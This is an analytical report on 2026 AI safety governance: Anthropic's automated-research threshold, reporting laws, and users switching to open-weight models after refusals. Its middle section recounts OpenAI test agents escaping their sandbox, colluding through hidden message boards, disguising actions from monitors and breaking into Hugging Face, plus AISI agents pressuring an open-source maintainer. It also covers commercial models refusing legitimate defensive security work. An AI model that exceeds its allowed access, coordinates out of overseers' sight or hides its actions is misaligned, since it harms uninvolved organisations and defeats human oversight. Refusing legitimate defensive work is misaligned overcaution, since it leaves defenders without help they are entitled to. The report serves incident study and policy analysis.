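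Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since the danger at issue is faster progress. But he also acknowledged that the same details are commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which cuts Anthropic made for safety and which to protect its business.

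An earlier review shows why outside access is useful. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that automated research posed very little risk. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

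Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research that a company can reach in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because they may still have to wait for experiments or computers.

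In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that its AI models had not caused most of the speedup in 2025, but thought they had since become a key factor. METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, with an uncertainty far larger than the gap between that figure and 2.

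METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, and agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold by then.

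Anthropic's position changed quickly in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On November 2 it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. A week later, it concluded in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. On November 10 it said in an amended filing that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

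Zinner argues that both November statements can be true, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the one about the model. METR had estimated a pace of about 1.9 only days before, and he thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmarks measure a model after the research that produced it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will react late. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe publicly.

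Anthropic's promise to delay models at this threshold depends on its rivals' position, so crossing the threshold may change very little about what the company builds. Its plans for this stage mainly involve supervision, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications, and McCandlish promised a report on its position within weeks.

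### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws with nearly identical wording on internal use of models. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, a Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The table follows the account Delaney and colleagues gave in April.

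| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | Assess the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk; protect against insiders and against models that copy themselves out |
| Regular reporting | Report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Tell the EU's AI Office how the company has used a model, including to develop or test other models |
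| Serious incidents | In California, report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Main limit | No minimum standard for the company's plan | Binds only companies that signed it; others must show compliance with the AI Act in another way |

Older laws may cover AI models used only inside a company, even if their drafters didn't have such use in mind. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could also cover internal use. A court or regulator would still have to accept that reading, and it is less clear whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that its developer never sells.

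The American laws leave companies a lot of freedom over what to put in their reports, so Delaney and colleagues proposed a common standard. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would explain why this is safe. The explanation would cover misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders, and report on the means, motive and opportunity for each. For a model, these are what it can do, whether tests or past incidents suggest that it would misbehave, and what misbehaviour its permissions and monitoring would fail to prevent or detect.

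Two of the proposed indicators would also help to separate displaced risk from remaining risk. The first describes what a company uses its models for and what permissions they have, and the second counts the people with each level of access. If a company published this information shortly before and after withholding a model, a sudden rise in internal users or permissions would suggest displacement, while a steady trend would suggest that the restriction had not changed internal use.

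Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send details of their defences against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a dishonest employee could use them to get around the defences. The details include the number of people with access to each model, so the public might have only half of the information needed for this comparison, and a regulator would have to make it.

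## Harm during the tests: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No customer was using the agents, and the filters and identity checks that limit what customers can do with a product did not apply inside the test.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

If a filter blocks a model halfway through an attack, the tester can't learn whether the model could have finished. OpenAI therefore runs its hacking tests without the filters it uses on its public products. The UK's AISI does the same when it tests other companies' models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders who can test only the filtered public product may miss dangerous abilities.

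Such a test is in effect a deployment that customers don't see, often on a large scale and with the least restricted version of a model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If one run in 1,000 led to harmful behaviour, 20,000 runs would produce about 20 cases. Safety then depends on the sandbox and on whether anyone is monitoring the runs.

### The break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with difficult work and cooperate with other agents, did most of the damage. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

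The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, agents start leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alarm leads staff to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
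| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes the compromised service offline, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19–20 | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
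| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own monitoring. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported the attack to the police and analysed it with a Chinese open-weight model after commercial models refused to help. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced because of the attack.

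The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also misused an application and an account belonging to customers of two other companies, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The known harm was therefore limited, but a criminal with the same access could probably have done much more.

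Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the chances OpenAI missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the people who handled the July 5 alarm did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some in May. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It now says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring.

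### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

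Many of these agents had tasks that unintentionally had no legitimate solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

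OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. If they are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This is only mildly reassuring, because with so many agents an attack can go ahead even if many refuse.

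The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would study and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their remit did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's response, so most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The records were also imperfect, because agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

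Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict of their own. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. This influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three real organisations during hacking tests. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose domain name happened to match a fictional target's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April.

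AISI had its own incident, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between July 25 and 28. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

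The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent: some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had escaped. It had not told them what they must not do with that access. Errors in some task descriptions also made it look as if no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct descriptions too. AISI had reason to expect trouble, because on July 21, four days before the first of these actions, it had reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

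Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That doesn't fit the evidence well, because AISI sells no models and Hugging Face had gone to the police before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI.

### How long outsiders did not know

| Event | Began | Became public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
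| Agents' message board in OpenAI's training | May 12 | August 5 | 85 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's part) | 5 days; 10 days |
| Attacks during Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | End of July | 3 to 4 months |
| AISI's incident | July 25 | August 4 | 10 days |

The August dates come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

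The public learned of the Hugging Face attack fastest because Hugging Face had good monitoring and chose to publish a report. A smaller company might have noticed nothing, leaving OpenAI with no public report to compare with its own findings. OpenAI's message board stayed secret much longer, even though some OpenAI staff had seen messages within two weeks.

The table can include only incidents that someone discovered, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour, and there may be more cases elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits at two outside testers. One was the security company Irregular, which, according to Johnson, also reported related incidents involving other laboratories in the same test environment. OpenAI's statement, as Johnson quotes it, gives no names or dates.

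### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19, blocked the test entirely the next day and stopped all use of the research model on July 25. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

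Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused some internal tests. It had resumed the outside tests by the end of August. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that outside organisations must meet new requirements before running high-risk tests.

AISI stopped all related tests within an hour of the alarm and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It decided that testers must justify internet access in each case, that monitoring must be able to block an agent during a run, and that someone must check that each task is solvable. On October 1 it published an update on the changes it had made and the remaining work.

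Anthropic's models have since behaved better in its own tests. The company put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them over 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

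### Safer tests or more realistic ones

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Without access, a tester may underestimate a model, and a developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. Irregular also acknowledges that most of the problems it found came from failures to control internet access, and that models often treated real targets as part of a simulation.

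The argument for tighter controls is that the people at risk never agreed to take part. Neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer who rejected the malicious code had any say in how the tests were run. AISI now accepts that containment should not rely on a model to stay within its limits.

Many of the new controls barely reduce what testers learn, if at all. A monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't lower its score, and neither does correcting a faulty task description. Testers face a harder choice when they cut off the internet, or when they stop a run early and never learn what the agent could have achieved. OpenAI could also have removed the 198 unsolved tasks, but a better model might solve some of them, and that would reveal a new ability.

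Simulations partly solve this problem. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a chance to attack software suppliers inside a simulated network. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI could thus study the kind of behaviour that had caused its July incident without exposing the public to it. The weakness is again that a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

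Running fewer capability tests would not remove the danger either. OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages during ordinary training, when one needed a missing file. Later in May, other agents in training used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Without capability tests, OpenAI would still have had a model that behaved this way and would have known less about what it could do.

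Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions despite the new controls, which supports their view. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

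### The dispute over AISI's access

Outside testers can also lose access for political reasons. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the report when the article came out.

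No one is reported to have given AISI's July incident as the reason. Still, it gives some support to limiting the number of testers, since each organisation that runs an unfiltered model is another place where something can go wrong. But a second tester can catch what the first one misses. AISI also publishes many of its results, while the US government's hacking tests are classified, so the public would learn less if American tests replaced British ones.

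AISI could still test the released products, but their safeguards would hide some of what the models can do. METR, another outside tester, lists an assessment of Opus 5.5, made in partnership with Anthropic and dated the day of the model's release. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in July for governments to test all models above a certain level of ability before release. His proposal doesn't specify which governments should do the testing, so the White House's reported request is compatible with it.

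AISI was shut out only briefly, and it tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before the November release. But access before release can come too late for a thorough test. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If American reviewers always go first, AISI will have even less time unless the companies share their models earlier or delay their releases.

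## Users who moved to open-weight models

People who lose access to a model, or get tired of its refusals, can switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. If a criminal switches and continues committing crimes, the restriction has displaced harm. The original developer also can no longer see the work of a security engineer or ordinary business that switches, but their switch doesn't make an attack more likely. Download counts and market shares don't separate these groups, so they are weak evidence of displaced harm.

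### What criminals say about open models

*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, part of a June 2026 report by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a growing preference for "uncensored" open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Open-weight models usually come with some training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the files can remove it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, claims that every open-weight model has a version without refusals.

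Forum users accepted open-weight models that were weaker than the best commercial ones in return for privacy, predictable behaviour and a model that wouldn't stop halfway through a job. One complained that the "censorship" of GPT models "gets stronger and stronger with each update", so refusals seem to be a reason for switching, alongside privacy and cost. But criminals who wanted better answers still turned to commercial models, and jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT continued to circulate.

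ReliaQuest doesn't say how many forums, posts or users it reviewed, so its review can't show how many criminals have switched. It may exaggerate the trend, because someone whose jailbreak works has little reason to ask a forum about alternatives. *AI Is Making Existing Cyberattacks Faster, Cheaper, and Harder to Detect* (2026), the press release for the report, also promotes ReliaQuest's own AI-based defences, so the company has a reason to make criminal use of AI sound alarming. Yet its conclusion about safeguards is fairly reassuring, since it finds that they still help if they push criminals towards weaker and less reliable models. In terms of the displacement quotient, some harm moves, but less than the restriction prevents.

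How much a criminal loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. For *Dark AI*, the security company BI.ZONE tested popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. Even the best scripts had broken or incomplete parts, which an experienced programmer could fix but a novice probably couldn't. A commentary in Lawfare argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. It describes an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and claims that Qwen 3.6 on a private computer could now do the same work. This is an opinion, not a test result, but if it is right, a frontier model's refusal does little to hinder an ordinary criminal.

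### Vetted accounts for sale

Some forum users instead wanted to get around the filters with an account in a programme for verified defenders. One wrote that the only stable options were OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 was smarter. Fable 5 had been out for at most two weeks when ReliaQuest announced its report, so this user had apparently taken its filters into account quickly.

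A seller first offered such accounts for $140 and later for up to $600, citing high demand. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims, and a criminal who advertises a vetted account may be cheating other criminals. If the accounts were real, the risk moved to another user of the same model instead of to another model. A developer can deal with that more easily because it can still read the requests and close the account. OpenAI has since required individual users to use hardware keys, which should also make these accounts harder to trade.

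### What attackers did after a refusal

Attackers' prompt logs are better evidence of what they do than forum posts, which show what people say they prefer. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells security products, uses the logs that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor leave on a computer. Most of the attackers in these logs didn't need another model, because the commercial one usually complied when they told it that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition.

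One Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. After arguing for a long time with a model that refused to help, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The attacker's AI agent copied the database of at least one app, with records of over 1,300 users, and prepared a withdrawal of funds. In this case the refusal delayed the attacker but didn't protect the victims.

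The Talos logs probably understate switching to open-weight models. They come mainly from tools that connect to commercial models, so an attacker who had moved entirely to a private model would be less likely to appear in them. They also come from people who carelessly left their logs where researchers could find them.

AI companies sometimes learn what happened after a refusal because the user comes back. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a politician who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

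The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running locally, but OpenAI doesn't claim that either one planned this campaign. The wider effort had hundreds of staff, who could have written the plan themselves. An organisation that large may turn to its employees, rather than another model, when a request is refused. The campaign also achieved little. Its most-viewed image that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the user wrote that social media platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days. Those removals probably limited the harm more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

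Other attackers use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation that used both ChatGPT and Claude. It also describes a Russian-origin network that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it and used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that in the cases OpenAI found, attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models.

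This is weak evidence that restrictions cause people to switch, because someone may choose a second model for its price or video quality. But it does show that these attackers already know the alternatives, which makes displacement more likely.

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic said that the hackers it caught between December 2025 and August 2026 had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. The filters may partly explain this, but Fable 5 was on public sale for only a little over two of those nine months. A hacker it refused could also have continued with Opus, in which case the misuse would have moved to another Anthropic model.

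### Large numbers that don't count switchers

Several organisations have published much larger counts. ThreatDown, a security vendor like BI.ZONE, counted downloads of models whose publishers advertise them as free of safeguards. Flashpoint, another security vendor, counted posts about criminal uses of AI for its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. Anthropic analysed accounts it had banned for malicious hacking.

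| Source | What it counted | What the count can't show |
|---|---|---|
| ThreatDown | 22 million downloads in 30 days, across more than 6,000 models | Who downloaded them and why, or how many people did |
| Flashpoint | Over 22 million posts in the first half of 2026 | How many people wrote them, or which models they had used before |
| BI.ZONE | 70% of the criminal AI models it studied were modified open-source ones | How many criminals used each model |
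| Anthropic | 832 banned accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | What the users did next, or what happened on other companies' models |

In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the most sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it. If so, the banned accounts overrepresent less careful attackers.

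Even a reliable count of criminals using open models would not measure how many switched because of restrictions. Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, found that underground AI services typically depend on jailbreaks, resold access to commercial models or modified open-weight models. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that attackers can build their own versions of these tools with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. A criminal who stops buying from an underground service and builds a tool this way may never have used a restricted model directly.

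The evidence therefore establishes that some attackers switch after a refusal, but not how many do or how much harm moves with them.

### Hugging Face's locked-out investigators

The best-documented switch by a defender took place in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial models from leading developers, but the work required sending them real attack commands and exploit code, and their safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News later identified Claude Opus and Fable as models that had blocked the requests.

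Hugging Face ran the analysis on GLM-5.2 instead, using its own computers. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and no stolen passwords or other sensitive data left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model of this kind before they need one, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further, calling on X for all defenders to get more powerful models without restrictions. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it benefits when others follow its advice, but its account of the refusals fits what many other defenders report.

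On July 21 OpenAI said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to CNA. By then Hugging Face had published its findings. OpenAI had an unusual reason to help, since its own agents had caused the damage. Another company under attack might have to wait for an identity check, so vetted access is much more useful to defenders who apply in advance.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that defenders are at a disadvantage if safeguards stop them while attackers still have capable models. This case only partly supports his point, because the attackers were OpenAI's own test agents and had not switched to an open model to escape a restriction. But the safeguards did delay the victim, and would have done so for longer without a good open-weight model. Evaluators who count the harm open models enable should also count this kind of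 help.

### Security researchers who prefer local models

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes a similar experience with a routine task in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his team's own open-source project for security problems. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model, so the team switched to an open-weight model. A fallback model keeps users with the same company only if they will accept weaker performance.

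In a TechCrunch report that the French site Begeek summarises, professional researchers gave several reasons for leaving American models. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, complained that the limits on these models seemed to change almost daily, even inside the programmes for vetted users. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards models such as GLM, which they can run without anyone's approval. A researcher at a smartphone component maker said that Anthropic's tools, when used outside its programme for vetted users, became almost useless once they detected security work.

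Confidentiality also matters to Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense. His team uses the leading commercial models to understand how software works, but prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits. He worries that an unreported flaw could leak from a cloud service or end up in a later model's training data. He might prefer local models even if the commercial ones never refused a request.

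A journalist chose this small group of researchers to interview, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk. Their accounts are good evidence of why some defenders leave, but not of how many do. Companies could supply better figures. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recommends that they record how often models refuse legitimate security work. If they also recorded what their staff did after each refusal, they could distinguish people who rephrased the request from those who changed models or gave up.

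David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has used a similar case to argue against the restrictions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had fixed 15 critical security flaws after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. His claim is about defensive work and doesn't show that the same filters fail to stop attackers. A decision to remove the filters would have to weigh the effects on both defenders and attackers.

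### What a developer loses with an honest user

When a defender moves to a local model, the original developer loses a customer and some information about which harmless requests its filters block. Neither loss is dangerous by itself, but the developer also loses the ability to detect misuse, which may matter later. For example, Anthropic could find the use of a stolen Claude access key in its own records. If criminals took over a company's local model, only the company could notice, and it may not be monitoring the model.

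Honest users who switch models can also distort estimates of how much misuse has moved. Suppose an open-weight model receives 1,000 more hacking-related requests a day after a developer adds a filter to its own model. If 950 of them come from defenders, at most 50 could be displaced misuse. An evaluator who counted all 1,000 as misuse would overstate the problem by a factor of at least 20, and might not be able to tell defenders from attackers using the requests alone.

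### Falling market shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share on the service fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to the newspaper Dawn. By June, DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, had a clear lead. Dawn linked the growing interest in open models to the US government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

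The dates don't fit that explanation well. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came on June 12, near the end of the period, and Fable 5 was too new to have accounted for much of Anthropic's earlier share. The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol came even later, before customers had come to depend on that model. Google, the third company in the total, had no model withdrawn.

Price is a more likely cause of much of the fall. Closed models had been getting more expensive, while open ones offered similar results on many tasks for less. GLM-5.2 also came out in June, so even a sudden change that month could be due to a good new model rather than a restriction.

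Some customers did say the restrictions changed their thinking. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, told Dawn that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, head of Barndoor AI, said that nobody buys from only one AI developer any more. The restrictions may therefore have had a larger effect after June, as businesses made sure they could switch quickly if it happened again.

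The three companies' share could also have fallen without customers leaving. If total use of OpenRouter grew by two-thirds over the period, the three handled as much work in June as in January, and all the growth went to their competitors. OpenRouter also attracts developers who want to switch easily, so its customers probably move more readily than a bank with a long contract or someone who pays for ChatGPT. Heavy users also count for more, since one company that runs cheap automated agents all day can outweigh thousands of people who ask a few questions.

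When customers use an open-weight model through OpenRouter, their requests still pass through OpenRouter and the company that runs the model, and either could check for misuse. The original developer can no longer observe these customers, but they are much easier to observe than people who run the same model at home.

### A comparison that could separate restrictions from price

OpenRouter could start by publishing each company's weekly share. If the June order drove customers away from Anthropic, its share should have dropped after June 12 by more than its earlier trend predicted, while Google's share should have stayed on trend or above it. A partial recovery in Anthropic's share after Fable returned on July 1 would be further evidence that the order caused the drop.

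A better test would follow the same customers across different kinds of work, because a price rise affects every request while a cybersecurity filter mostly affects security work. Suppose American models received 60% of these customers' security requests and 60% of their translation requests before a new filter, then 35% of the security requests and 50% of the translation requests afterwards. The 10-point fall in translation would reflect price and other general causes. Security work would have fallen by 25 points, and the extra 15 could be due to the filter, unless a competitor had released a model that was especially good at security in the same weeks.

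Anthropic made such a test possible in August, when it narrowed the biology filter on Fable 5 without replacing the model. If the old filter had driven biologists away, their use of Fable 5 should have risen over the following weeks relative to that of customers in unrelated fields. Anthropic could check this for its own customers, and OpenRouter could check whether any of the biologists had come back from an open-weight model.

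## How soon open-weight models match a restricted one

A developer that restricts a model can't stop other companies from building an equally capable one. Once another company publishes the weights of such a model, anyone can use the dangerous capability without a filter or an identity check. The restriction will then only have delayed access, and how much that delay helped depends on how long it lasted and what defenders did with it.

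### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first estimate of this delay for hacking ability. Testers looked for closed models that scored about the same as two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. They measured the delay as the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's.

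One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or breaking a code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest need over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The other part used simulated network attacks, including the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete.

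| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | none; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That slightly understates the gap for V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out.

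AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The networks also have no active defenders. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. The testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. They made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

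The result for the short tasks looks fairly solid. When AISI used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 20 times as much text per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones. In its own tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. In overall ability, it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was two months older than Opus 4.6. Open models may therefore be catching up faster in hacking than in overall ability.

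Open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for V4-Pro being weaker.

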